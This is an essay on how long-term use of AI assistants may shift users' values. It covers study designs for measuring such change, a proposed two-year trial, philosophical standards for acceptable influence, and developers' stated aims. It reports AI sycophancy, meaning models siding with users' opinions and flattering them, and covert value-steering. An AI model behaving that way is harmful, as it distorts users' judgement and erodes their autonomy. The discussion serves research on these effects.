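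Sycophancy should push people apart instead. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the finished versions of all three open models sided with the user's stated opinion at least 91% of the time. Opinions at 3 and 7 could then drift towards 2.6 and 7.4. User profiles should strengthen this effect, since they increase inappropriate agreement. The range of topics among the ChatGPT data donors widened, which isn't evidence that the donors grew more alike but doesn't rule it out.

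Training on user ratings could reinforce either pattern. If people come to share a model's priorities, they will probably rate replies with those priorities more highly, and the next model will learn from their ratings. If they get used to being agreed with, they will reward replies that agree with whatever each of them already thinks. Both could happen at once. After using an assistant, Joan and her brother could each be surer of their own side of the quarrel, and both could start to see it more as a matter of money and success.

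## How to measure changes that take months or years

If Joan and her brother both end the year thinking more about money, their assistants may or may not be the reason. Researchers can't observe the same year of Joan's life without an assistant, so they have to compare it with other people's lives or with another part of her own, and each comparison measures something slightly different.

### Substitutes for the missing year

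Researchers can tell people how much to use an assistant. In the 28-day study that Shi and colleagues analysed, everyone got a daily reminder to talk to ChatGPT. If a random half had used no AI, the study could have identified the effect of starting to use an assistant, but only on a schedule. People who open an assistant because a reminder has arrived may form a different habit from people who open it because a letter is overdue.

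It is easier to give everyone an assistant and vary how it behaves, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth and Ibrahim and colleagues did with sycophancy. This isolates the effect of one feature but can't detect effects that all the versions share. People may also respond differently to a researcher's chatbot than to one they chose themselves. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) tested this with 139 users of companion apps, which are chatbots sold as friends or partners. Participants talked to a plain "Study Bot" for four weeks, and the researchers compared how they responded to it and to their own companions.

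A gentler method is to encourage some people to use AI and leave the others alone. In a five-week trial that Guingrich and Graziano describe, researchers urged 89 people to talk to a chatbot in a social and emotional way for at least ten minutes a day, and told 60 others to carry on as normal. Some people ignore the encouragement and some in the other group use AI anyway, so the difference between the groups understates the effect of use. Suppose encouragement raises the share of daily users from 20% to 60%, and the groups' values then differ by 0.04 standard deviations. The encouragement changed whether 40% of people used AI daily, so the effect on them is 0.04/0.4 = 0.1 standard deviations.

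That calculation assumes that encouragement affects people only by getting them to use the assistant. Urging people to talk about their feelings every day might affect them even if they never open the app. The result also applies only to people who respond to encouragement, so it is weak evidence about Joan, who would use the assistant anyway.

A deactivation experiment does study people like Joan and shows what changes when established users stop, but it is hard to enforce. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services in Chrome and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Someone who used a different assistant on their phone could have gone undetected unless they admitted it. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group had complied fully, compared with 92% of the one-day group.

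*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed ten South Korean workers who relied heavily on assistants as they went without them for four working days and wrote at least five diary entries a day. Ten people are too few to estimate an average effect, but a diary can record the moment when someone goes to use an assistant and can't, which is the best time to find out what triggered the habit.

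A ban or a long outage lets researchers study people who would never volunteer to give up AI, because it affects everyone in a place at once. In spring 2023, for example, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority issued an order. Researchers could compare Italians with Spaniards before, during and after such a ban, as long as nothing else changed in just one country. However, people can get around a ban. Researchers also can't schedule one, so to study values they would need to have measured them in both countries before it began.

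Finally, researchers can follow people over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. None of the randomised trials described so far kept people on an assigned assistant for as long as four months. Observational panels can last much longer, and participants use AI as they choose, but these panels don't separate the effects of AI from the effects of people's reasons for using it.

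### Which came first

According to Faisal, a Harvard-led study found that daily AI users were 30% more likely to experience moderate depression. That figure alone can't show whether the AI use or the depression came first, or whether something else, such as unemployment, caused both.

Researchers with a panel often try to separate these possibilities with a cross-lagged model. For example, they predict December loneliness from January loneliness and January AI use, then predict December AI use from the same two measures. If January use predicts December loneliness among people who were equally lonely in January, use appears to have come first. Akbulut and colleagues suggest such models for testing whether feeling closer to a chatbot leads people to tell it more, since the two rose together in their trial.

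However, these models can find an effect where none exists. Suppose that AI use does nothing to loneliness, but some people are always lonelier than others and use AI more. Loneliness and use correlate at 0.25. Questionnaire answers vary from day to day, so people's January and December loneliness scores correlate at only 0.7. The model's estimate for the effect of January use, in standard deviations, is then

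(0.25 − 0.25 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.25²) = 0.08

This false effect is almost as large as the real effects researchers hope to find. It appears because the January score measures someone's general loneliness imperfectly, and their AI use provides some of the missing information.

Newer versions of the model separate a person's usual level from temporary departures from it, which takes at least three surveys. These versions remove the false effect in this example, but not the influence of an event that changes both variables, such as a divorce in June. The interval between surveys also matters, because a yearly survey will probably miss an effect that appears within a week and fades within a month.

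### What to measure

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, sort the possible long-term effects of chatbots into four groups:

| Group | Effects |
|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Attachment to the AI; emotional dependence that displaces other people |
| Cognitive | Lost skills; misplaced trust in AI |
| Epistemic | Delusions; converging opinions; persuasion spread over many sessions; drifting values and goals |
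| Clinical | Mental-health problems; compulsive use |

Each effect on the list comes with an explanation of why a single session would not reveal it. Skills, for instance, fade through lack of practice, which doesn't show in any one conversation. The list is a good guide to possible harms, but it omits much of what might change in Joan. It leaves out character, and it includes habits only when they become compulsive.

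Schwartz's questionnaire is the obvious tool for measuring values. A chat with an assistant can briefly shift people's priorities, so researchers should wait some days after a participant last uses one before giving the questionnaire, and preferably give it twice.

Habit scales should name a specific action, such as opening the assistant before writing a difficult message. The newer scales for problematic chatbot use measure the problems that use causes, not how automatic it is. Someone could open the assistant automatically every morning without it causing them any trouble.

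Questionnaires record what people say about themselves, so a long study also needs to measure what they choose to do. Researchers could give participants $50 and let them keep it or donate some of it. With permission, they could also count participants' calls and messages to friends, without reading the messages, to see whether people who say they prefer an AI contact their friends less.

Friends and colleagues can report on traits that Joan can't judge in herself. Carol knows whether Joan still asks about her life, and Joan's brother knows how she says no. But participants tend to nominate people who like them, and each of those people sees only part of the participant's life. They may also be judging the assistant without knowing it. If Carol mostly hears from Joan by message, she could report that Joan has become more tactful when the assistant has only changed her drafts. Researchers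 should therefore ask how the participant behaves in person.

Chat logs are the cheapest source of data, but they are also the easiest to misread. Mitchell and colleagues describe growing interest in using models to estimate people's psychological traits from their text instead of giving them a questionnaire. They warn that, unless properly validated, such estimates are only weak approximations that hold in particular contexts. People who never mention a feeling may still have it, and many of the methods have a Western bias. A model could also mistake a temporary worry for a change in values, for example if Joan asks more about money because the building firm has a bad autumn.

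Logs also don't show what users do after a conversation ends. When Anthropic studied how Claude might distort users' judgement, it therefore mostly had to rate the potential for harm rather than actual harm. For example, a log may include a confrontational message that Claude drafted, but it usually doesn't show whether the user sent it or regretted it.

Logs are good at showing when things happened. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who raises mental-health problems ten times. Raising them ten times in one conversation may just be curiosity, but raising them once a week for ten weeks is more worrying.

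### Problems that grow with time

People who stay in long studies differ from those who drop out. *How do people plan digitally* (2026) studied users of a planning app and found that 14.9% of the most engaged users completed the final survey, compared with 5.1% of the least engaged. The most engaged group made up 11% of users but 21% of those who completed the survey. A researcher who looked only at the final answers would overestimate how much people liked planning with an app.

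Dropout can also make a group appear to change its mind. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes yearly interviews about AI with museum staff, whose number fell from 23 in 2023 to 19 in 2026. Both collection researchers withdrew, including one of the strongest critics of AI. Resistance to AI seemed to soften in later years, perhaps partly because these two had left.

Random assignment doesn't prevent bias if the groups lose different kinds of people. A flattering assistant, for example, might keep the participants who enjoy flattery and drive away the rest. Continuing to survey people after they stop using the assistant helps. *Living with AI Companions* did this with 108 people who had given up chatbots, and recorded their use as zero. It also applied a Heckman correction, which estimates who is likely to return for later surveys and adjusts the results. This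 correction works best when researchers know something that affects whether people return but not how they have changed, such as a randomly chosen payment for the survey.

Even people who stay in a study may start to interpret its questions differently. Suppose Joan rates her patience at 5 out of 7 in January. By December, she has read a thousand patient replies from an AI assistant and expects more of a patient person, so she gives herself a 4 although she behaves as before. Researchers can check for this by asking her to rate the same description of a stranger each time, such as a man who explains the same bill to his mother three times and then sighs. If her rating of the stranger also falls by a point, her standard has probably changed rather than her patience. The Claude users who felt less capable after six months could also have changed their standards rather than become less capable.

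Asking people about how they have changed can also change them. The museum study warns that yearly interviews may have made people pay more attention to AI, or prepare a neat story of personal growth for the interviewer. Someone who answers questions about honesty every month may think about honesty more. To measure this effect, researchers can question a randomly chosen part of each group only at the beginning and end.

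A newer worry is that participants may use AI to answer the survey. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people on Prolific, the site where Zhao and colleagues recruited, whether they used AI in their work there. About 73% said they did not, and the rest said they used it for minor wording changes. People may under-report this because they could lose paid work by admitting it. In a deactivation experiment, only the group that still has AI can use it to polish its answers, so the groups could differ in writing style even if they think alike.

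Assistants change during a study too. Researchers can avoid this by using an open model that they never update, but after two years it would be outdated, and many participants would switch to a better one. It seems more realistic to give every group each new model on the same day and vary only the instructions. The result would then show the effect of the instructions across several models. Researchers can also study the updates themselves. Anthropic sampled Claude Code conversations from before and after a model release so that METR, an independent evaluator, could compare how people used the tool. If a company released an update to randomly chosen users a few weeks early, researchers could separate its effect from seasonal changes.

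People who don't use AI are becoming harder to find. Zhao and colleagues expect this to make experiments that introduce people to AI increasingly difficult, and they see deactivation, where users stop using AI, as a complement. The remaining non-users will probably also become less like everyone else in age, work and attitude, so they will be a poorer guide to what Joan would be like without an assistant.

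### How many people a study needs

The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. With two equal groups, the number in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7/d²

Here d is the true effect size. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For d = 0.1, each group needs about 1,570 people at the end of the study. If only 28% come back, as in the six-month panel of Claude users, each group has to start with about 5,600.

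Measuring people's values well at the start of a study reduces the number of people it needs. If their values in January correlate at 0.7 with their values at the end, the January scores account for 0.7² = 49% of the variation in the final ones. Researchers can remove that part, so they need only 51% as many people as they would without the January scores.

| Effect (d) | Needed at the end, per group | With a starting measure (r = 0.7) | Must start if 28% return |
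|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 174 | 89 | 318 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 200 | 715 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 801 | 2,860 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,203 | 11,440 |

The correlation between the starting measure and later ones usually weakens over time, and at 0.5 a starting measure reduces the number of people needed by only a quarter. Encouragement designs need far more people. In the earlier example, an effect of 0.1 on those who responded to the encouragement produced a difference of only 0.04 between the groups, and detecting that would take about 9,800 people per group without a starting measure.

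Zhao and colleagues planned their experiment to detect an effect of 0.3 and found one of 0.10 on loneliness. Repeated surveys made their estimate more precise than the simple formula would give. But statistically significant estimates from studies with limited power tend to be too large, so the real effect may be smaller than 0.10.

Retention depends on more than a study's length. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) kept 70% of its 1,999 American participants after one month and 52% after two. The year-long panel of Character.AI users kept 37%. The consumer confidence study also shows why a comparison group matters. The midterm elections and a fall in share prices happened between its last two surveys, and either could have changed people's answers.

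### After people stop using an assistant

A difference between groups on the last day of a trial could reflect a lasting change or the temporary effect of a conversation that morning. To tell which, researchers have to measure people again after they stop using the assistant. If a difference of 0.2 standard deviations shrinks to 0.02 within three days, the assistant mostly affected what was on people's minds. If a difference of 0.15 remains after two months, the assistant is more likely to have changed their values.

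Long follow-ups are possible. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed participants from the five-week encouragement trial about a year later, mainly to find out which individuals had developed problematic use. Everyone got the same survey, whatever their original group. Comparing the original groups could also show whether the encouragement had a lasting effect, but everyone could use AI as they liked in the meantime. Even if all 149 people had returned, the comparison could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.47 standard deviations or more.

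### Simulated users

Because long studies are slow and expensive, some researchers simulate the users. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on users aged 3 to 29, played by other language models. Each simulated user talked to a companion for 30 days, with up to seven exchanges a day. After each day, a "director" model updated the user's psychological state, for example by raising an "attachment craving" score, which ranged from 0 to 1 and could change by at most 0.2 a day. Another model rated the companion's behaviour for safety from 0 to 4.

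Shen and colleagues ran 432 such trials and calculated the share in which the average safety score up to a given day was at least as high as the first day's score. By day 30, this share had fallen to between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the model. They conclude that short tests overestimate safety and that a stable estimate takes about 20 days, or 140 exchanges.

The numbers support this conclusion less than they seem to. On the first day, the share is 100% by definition. If a model never got worse and its daily scores varied at random around a fixed average, the share would still fall to roughly 50% by day 30, because the first day's score would be above that average about half the time. The mean across the six models was 47%. Some of them may have deteriorated, but this measure can't distinguish that from chance. Plotting the average score for each day would be more informative.

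A simulation also can't show how much real people change. Simulated users change according to rules that the researchers wrote and a language model's predictions of how people behave. Events outside the conversations, such as a friend moving away, are missing unless someone writes them in. Shen and colleagues describe their method as a way to probe for risks and don't claim that their simulated users represent the population. Mitchell and colleagues add that simulations become unrealistic over long periods, tend to reproduce stereotypes, and can't reveal risks that are absent from the model's training data.

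Simulations are still useful for deciding what to test on people, especially when the users are small children, who should not be exposed to a harmful companion. Researchers can also check simulations against data from real people. The consumer-confidence study surveyed Americans three times after its language model's knowledge cutoff to compare simulated changes of opinion with real ones. A simulation of changing values would need a similar check over a much longer period.

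### A trial under way in Oxford

The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* is a randomised trial lasting several months that examines whether prolonged use of language models changes how people see other people. For example, users might come to find colleagues slow and ill-informed compared with an assistant, or friends too ready to disagree. The trial also examines whether an assistant's apparent gender affects users' beliefs about men and women, and whether any change in beliefs makes people more or less likely to help or harm others.

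The project runs from January to December 2026, and its page listed no results as of July. The trial should last longer than most earlier ones and includes outcomes beyond people's opinions of AI. But it studies how people perceive others, which may change faster than values do.

### A two-year study of values

A study of values could ask whether 18 months of personal advice from an assistant changes how people weigh their own success against other people's welfare. It would recruit 7,500 adults who already use an assistant every day, give them free access to the same one, and randomly divide them into three equal groups:

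- The ordinary group gets the standard assistant.
- The balanced group gets the same assistant with an instruction to give other people's interests as much space as the user's own.
- The practical group gets a version that helps with work, facts and everyday tasks but declines personal questions, except to direct people to help in an emergency.

Comparing the ordinary and practical groups would show the effect of having personal advice available. Comparing the ordinary and balanced groups would show whether the assistant's emphasis matters. Nobody would have to give up AI for two years. Few people would agree to that, and at the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues paid, it would cost over $4,000 per person. Some people in the practical group will take their personal questions to another assistant. The researchers should ask about this but keep those people in their original group for the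 analysis, since removing them would undo the random assignment.

The main outcome is the difference between people's scores for self-enhancement (achievement and power) and self-transcendence (care for others and the wider world).

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Two values questionnaires a fortnight apart, ratings of described strangers, a choice about sharing $50, and reports from two people who know the participant |
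| 1–18 | Participants use their assigned assistant, and each group gets new models on the same day |
| 6 and 12 | A random half of each group repeats the values questionnaire |
| 18 | Everyone repeats all the measures from month 0, and the assigned use ends |
| 24 | Everyone repeats them once more, after six months of using whatever they like |

Participants answer each questionnaire after a week without any AI assistant. Interviewers who don't know which group a participant is in ask the questions by phone, which makes it harder for participants to use AI to answer. They can withdraw access to their data at any time and still take part in the surveys.

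With two main comparisons, a cautious researcher would halve the permitted risk of a false positive for each, which raises the 15.7 in the formula to about 19. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would then take about 970 people per group at month 18, assuming a correlation of 0.7 with the starting scores. If 40% of the 2,500 people in each group stay that long, 1,000 will remain. Keeping 40% is optimistic for an online panel, so the study would have to pay people well for each survey.

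The researchers should state in advance that they will count a result as evidence against an effect only if the whole range of plausible values lies within 0.1 standard deviations of zero. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough, because a small or badly run study can produce one even if the effect is real. With 1,000 people per group, an estimated difference of 0.02 would have a range of about −0.05 to 0.09. That would be good evidence that access to personal advice does not shift people's average priorities by as much as 0.1 standard deviations in 18 months. The researchers would also have to compare the spread of scores in each group, in case the assistant pushed people in opposite directions.

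Other results would count against particular explanations. If the groups differ at month 18 but not at month 24, the assistant's influence did not last. If they differ on the questionnaire but make the same choices with the $50 and seem the same to their friends, the assistant may have changed only how people describe themselves. If the difference is as large at month 6 as at month 18, conversations after month 6 did not increase the influence.

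## Which changes in a user's values are acceptable

If the two-year study found that personal advice from an assistant makes people care a little more about their own success, it would not show whether that change matters or whether it is bad. Some people neglect their own interests, and a year of good advice might correct that.

By December, Joan is calmer and gets more done, but she has less patience with her friends. She has noticed this and is content with it. Whether she and the developer should be content depends on which changes in a person's values are acceptable.

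### Why an assistant can't leave people's values alone

An assistant that answers questions can't avoid influencing its users' values, so the simplest rule, which would forbid all such influence, is unworkable. If Joan asks for three ways to reply to her brother, one of them has to come first, and people tend to favour the first option they see. In *Nudging for changing selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2023) describes an experiment in which people tended to prefer the first salesperson they met, even when the second appeared only seconds later. Shuffling the replies would give each the same chance of coming first, but the assistant would still have to choose which three to offer.

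Refusing to answer also has effects. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that in politics even inaction can favour a side, and that models inherit biases from the people who produce and select their training data. Users may also see attempts at neutrality as censorship. The paper still argues that developers can approximate neutrality if they consider what they give up for it.

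People often welcome influence on their values. In Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), a man called Giang takes everything seriously and wishes he valued frivolity a little more. His friend Gail has the balance right, and he knows his preferences will move towards hers if he sees her more often. Few people would object if he did.

Other changes are easy to accept because they come from learning. If Joan finds out that her brother needs the money for a dentist and not a motorbike, she may become more generous. When Sharma and colleagues classified conversations with Claude, they did not count a change in values as distortion if it followed from correcting a factual mistake, nor did they count help with putting into words values the user already held. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) contrasts this kind of learning with genuine value change, which leaves a person with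 different preferences but no better information. Genuine value change is hard to judge, and there are at least five standards for doing so.

### What the user wants now

An assistant could take Joan's goals as given and help her reach them. Pettigrew calls the political version of this approach "means paternalism". It allows a government to steer people towards better ways of getting what they want, but not to change what they want. Most requests to an assistant fit this standard. For example, if Joan wants a client to pay by Friday, the assistant can help her without deciding what makes a good life.

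Judging a change by what the user wants works less well when her wants conflict. Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. He gave the example of an unwilling addict, who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Similarly, a user named Joan may want an assistant to tell her that she was right to snap at her brother, and also wish that she didn't need to hear it.

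Always siding with the second-order desire can also be a mistake. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Her reluctance seems more her own than her wish to be rid of it. On many questions, people have no settled preference. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) cites the behavioural economics finding that individuals lack a stable ranking of their options.

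What people want may also depend on what they think they can get. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls this adaptive preference formation. If the aim is to satisfy desires, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, because he no longer wants them. Elster points out that if people's preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them. Suppose Joan decides that she never much liked talking on the phone because Carol is always busy. An assistant that fills Joan's evenings would then satisfy her preferences.

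Some adapted preferences are sensible. For example, a runner with bad knees who comes to love swimming hasn't fooled herself. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational, and would distinguish them from the fox's sour grapes by how the person appraises them.

A different problem arises when people try to want something new, which Agnes Callard calls aspiration. Katsafanas (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* that an aspirant works towards caring about something they so far only partly understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a would-be wine connoisseur, who can't yet taste what there is to appreciate. An assistant that served only their present taste might keep recommending sweet wines. Callard argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that learning to value something new can't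 be reduced to satisfying the values one already has.

### What the user approves of later

Perhaps Joan should judge the change in December, when she knows what it is like. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed such a test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. A nudge passes if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew takes this to mean their judgement after the event, with plenty of time, all the relevant evidence and no errors of reasoning. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar standard for AI called reflective endorsement, which is how far a person, judging by the preferences they end up with, supports the whole course of events that led there. This standard leaves room for growth and lets the person whose life it is make the final judgement.

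However, people who have been successfully manipulated also approve of how they have changed. In *Becoming a Vampire*, L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that all your friends have become vampires and tell you they would never go back. Their enthusiasm is poor evidence about whether you should become one, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Becoming a vampire would be a transformative experience, which teaches people something they couldn't have known beforehand and changes what they care about. Paul thinks some real decisions, such as whether to have a first child, are like this.

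The ideal conditions don't solve the problem, because they remove mistakes about facts and logic but leave in place the new values that the manipulator wanted. Suppose that 90% of people whose values changed through honest advice approve afterwards, and so do 80% of people whose values changed through manipulation. Joan's approval then raises the odds that her advice was honest by a factor of only 90/80, or about 1.1. If she regretted the change, the odds of manipulation would double, because 20/10 = 2. In this invented example, her approval is very weak evidence of honest advice, although regret would be a useful warning of manipulation.

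People may also approve whichever way things turn out. Joan might have been just as content in December if she had been a devoted friend with an untidy office. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) accepts that the test is ambiguous when people would be content with either of two results, or when the nudge itself produces the later preference. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test gives no single answer for life-changing experiences.

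An obvious repair is to ask people both before and after, but Pettigrew has a counterexample. Someone slightly prefers becoming a parent to staying child-free, and would still prefer it afterwards. But parenthood would greatly lower the value they put on their life as a whole. They approve at both times, yet they seem better off without the child. Pettigrew therefore combines the values of a person's present and future selves. In his example, the present self gets three times as much weight:

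| Case | Staying child-free | Parenthood, valued now | Parenthood, valued afterwards | Parenthood, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | 12 | 8 | 128 | ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 |
| Unhappy Parent | 120 | 128 | 12 | ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 |

A nudge towards parenthood fails the test if the person would become an unhappy parent, since 99 is less than 120. It passes if they would become a happy parent, even if they currently prefer to stay child-free.

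The second result shows that a manipulator can still pass the test by making people fond enough of an outcome. In the first row, parenthood scores higher once the later self values it at more than 24, because ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 24 = 12. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul also objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future self like somebody else and assumes that the two selves' values can be compared on one scale.

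### A fair process

If approval can't distinguish good influence from bad, how the change happened might. By this standard, a change is acceptable if the person heard reasons for it, knew who or what was influencing them, and could return to their earlier values. The standard doesn't require anyone to decide which values are best, and developers can check much of it without knowing what the user is thinking. *Nudge FORGOOD*, a framework for governments and other organisations that use nudges, includes fairness, openness and respect among its seven considerations.

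People also have preferences about how they change, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls preference-change preferences. Joan might be happy for an assistant to make her more patient but not fonder of the assistant, and a developer could find this out by asking her. According to the paper, though, a weak preference of this kind should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

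Nobody knows everything that has shaped them, so disclosure can't require that. Colburn's narrower test rules out covert influence, which explains a person's commitment only while it stays hidden from them. In one of his examples, a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and people in the audience start to want some. Anyone who learns about the frames will either disown the desire or find a reason of their own to keep it. Giang, by contrast, knows why he is becoming more light-hearted, and knowing doesn't stop him. For Colburn, people decide for themselves what is valuable only if they would endorse what they value on reflection and covert influence hasn't undermined that reflection.

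A year of daily use makes all three conditions harder to meet. An assistant could give honest reasons in every reply and still mention money first each time. Telling people about a slant may not protect them, as the autocomplete experiments found. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit advised people to approach big decisions in reversible steps, such as living together before marrying, but small steps can also hide a big decision. The encyclopedia entry describes how love changes people gradually, although neither the first coffee nor the first dinner is transformative. Joan likewise never had a day when she could have decided whether to become less patient. She can easily delete the app, but Carol may have stopped expecting her to call by then.

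A fair process can also change someone's values for the worse. A person can hear good reasons, know exactly who is offering them, remain free to leave at any point, and still become meaner.

### The capacity to judge for oneself

Joan could be wrong about the values she comes to hold, and so could her assistant. If she can still examine her values and change her mind, she has a chance of correcting a mistake. So even people who disagree about everything else she should value have a reason to protect her judgement.

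*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) takes Socratic philosophical conversation as its model for AI systems, arguing that it is so far the only general way to change people's views while preserving their autonomy. Callard's account of teaching similarly allows a teacher to change a student's values profoundly, provided the student does the work. She writes in *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) that parents and teachers can transform people, but they "assist, rather than substitute for" the person's own activity. Her main example in *Liberal education and the possibility of valuational progress* is a liberal arts education.

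One way to apply the standard is to ask Joan to explain, without the assistant, why she thinks her brother's request is unreasonable and what he would say in reply. If she does this better than she did in January, her judgement has improved, whether or not she lends him the money.

Questions can steer people too. Someone deciding whether to lend money may decide differently if asked "What would the loan cost you?" rather than "What does he need?" And late at night, many people would rather have a draft than be asked questions. A more serious objection is that people disagree about the value of independent judgement. Some religious people think it wiser to defer to a tradition or an elder, and an assistant that keeps asking for their own opinion pushes them away from doing so. Good judgement also doesn't guarantee good aims, since a person could argue both sides of a question well and still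 choose the cruel option.

### Good character, and who decides what it is

One reason to judge changes in values by whether they improve a person's character is that becoming callous after a year with an assistant would be bad even if the person changed freely. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared several personas for an assistant that gives moral advice, in a study with a sample of 360. A "Virtue Exemplar" scored highest for suitability, though that score doesn't show that anyone became a better person. The paper recommends that such assistants point out users' blind spots and gently offer alternatives, instead of reflecting the moral views users already have.

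It also leaves open who should define virtue, which political philosophers have long disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that perfectionists base their ethics or politics on an objective account of the good. Many of them conclude that institutions may promote good lives. Defenders of liberal neutrality reply that the state should not favour one idea of the good life over another. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* examines Gerald Gaus's argument for this view. Gaus holds that coercing people without justification is wrong and that political power is always coercive, so every use of it needs a moral justification.

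That argument applies less strongly to a company, which can't tax or imprison Joan and which she can leave. Pettigrew's worry applies better. He thinks a government that shapes its citizens' ends abuses its power, even if they later endorse those ends, and he suggests that the same may be true of any actor with great power over people's lives. A company that advises hundreds of millions of people might have that kind of power. It also answers to investors instead of voters, and some virtues, such as self-reliance, could reduce its sales.

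An AI assistant's users also disagree about virtue. One may think a good brother lends his sibling money without asking why, while another thinks such loans keep the sibling helpless. If the assistant adopts either view, it takes sides in many families' disagreements.

Perfectionists can reply, with good reason, that the company will influence people's character anyway. If it doesn't choose a direction, its users' ratings will determine one. Perfectionists don't have to be bossy, either. According to Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, whether perfectionism supports liberty depends on what it counts as good, and a version that includes autonomy among the goods favours freedom. Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, describes how Raz combined liberalism with perfectionism in this way. On this view, protecting people's capacity to judge for themselves is already a modest form of perfectionism.

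The neutral side seems right about conflicts between loyalty and thrift, since thoughtful people disagree about which should win. It is less convincing about patience with friends, which almost every moral tradition praises. A developer also doesn't need a full theory of virtue to avoid making people curt, because it takes less authority to avoid damaging a trait than to instill one. And if Joan asks for help in becoming more patient, she has chosen that ideal herself. The assistant then helps her as Gail helps Giang, although the assistant's developer, unlike Gail, has shareholders.

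### Calmer, busier and less patient

The five standards give different verdicts on Joan's year:

| Standard | Verdict on the facts so far | A fact that could reverse or settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants now | Acceptable, because she asked for help with work and worries | In January she would have put her friends before her peace of mind |
| What she approves of later | Acceptable, because she is content | She stops being content once she hears how she has treated Carol |
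| Fair process | Unclear | Her impatience grew out of a feature that works only while she is unaware of it |
| Capacity to judge | Unclear | Without the assistant, she can no longer work out why a friend is upset |
| Good character | Probably a loss, despite the calm | She used to be too patient, and her friends took advantage of it |

Two different histories would fit these facts. In one, a friend used to ring Joan most nights and complain for an hour. The assistant asked what she wanted to do about it, and she decided to end the calls after twenty minutes. She now sleeps and works better. She is less patient than she was, but Aristotle would say that a person can be too patient. This change could be acceptable under all five standards.

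In the other history, the assistant answered at once, usually agreed and never needed anything from Joan. She gradually came to find her friends slow and demanding, but thinks she has just become more selective about how she spends her time. The change may still meet the first two standards, because she got the help she asked for and likes the result. It fails the fair-process standard if her new attitude depends on not knowing where it came from. If she also no longer notices when she hurts people, her judgement has got worse. Her impatience fails the character standard either way.

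To find out which history is true, someone could show Joan how the change probably happened, let her spend a few weeks without the assistant, and then ask her again. Her answer would not be conclusive, because she would still be judging with her new values. But she would have little to reconsider if the first history were true, and she might be dismayed if the second were.

Carol's opinion should count too, because she has lost a patient friend and Joan's contentment doesn't make up for that. But under the first two standards, Carol counts only if Joan considers her, and the next two mainly protect Joan. Carol counts more directly under the character standard, since patience is a virtue partly because of what it does for other people.

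Joan can also be content with the year as a whole without being content with every change in it. Suppose she would rate her calm at +5, her productivity at +3 and her impatience at −2. The total is +6, so she tells the developer that she is happy with the year. This doesn't justify the impatience unless the calm depends on it. If she could have had the same calm and kept her patience, the total would have been +8. A developer who asked only whether she liked the result wouldn't learn whether the impatience was avoidable.

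## What developers aim for and which design choices help

The largest developers say they want to do more than satisfy users like Joan, and they have begun adding features meant to protect people over time. They have published few tests of whether those features work.

### What the developers say they want

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe in *Claude's Constitution* the character that Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to have, and the company trains Claude on the text. They ask Claude to weigh a user's request against considerations such as the user's right to run their own life and their "long-term flourishing". They want people to come back to Claude only for the reason they come back to a good friend, which is that it does them good. People can acceptably rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to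 learn to write it, but if they have said they want to become a better programmer, Claude should take that into account.

If Joan asks for a message refusing her brother a loan, a draft respects her request, while helping her find her own words would make her more independent. The right reply therefore depends on which she wants, and she may not have said. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants. They say unhelpful replies have real downsides. To avoid imposing one idea of a good life, they want Claude to draw on what people already widely recognise, such as that flattery and isolation are corrosive and that moralising is disrespectful.

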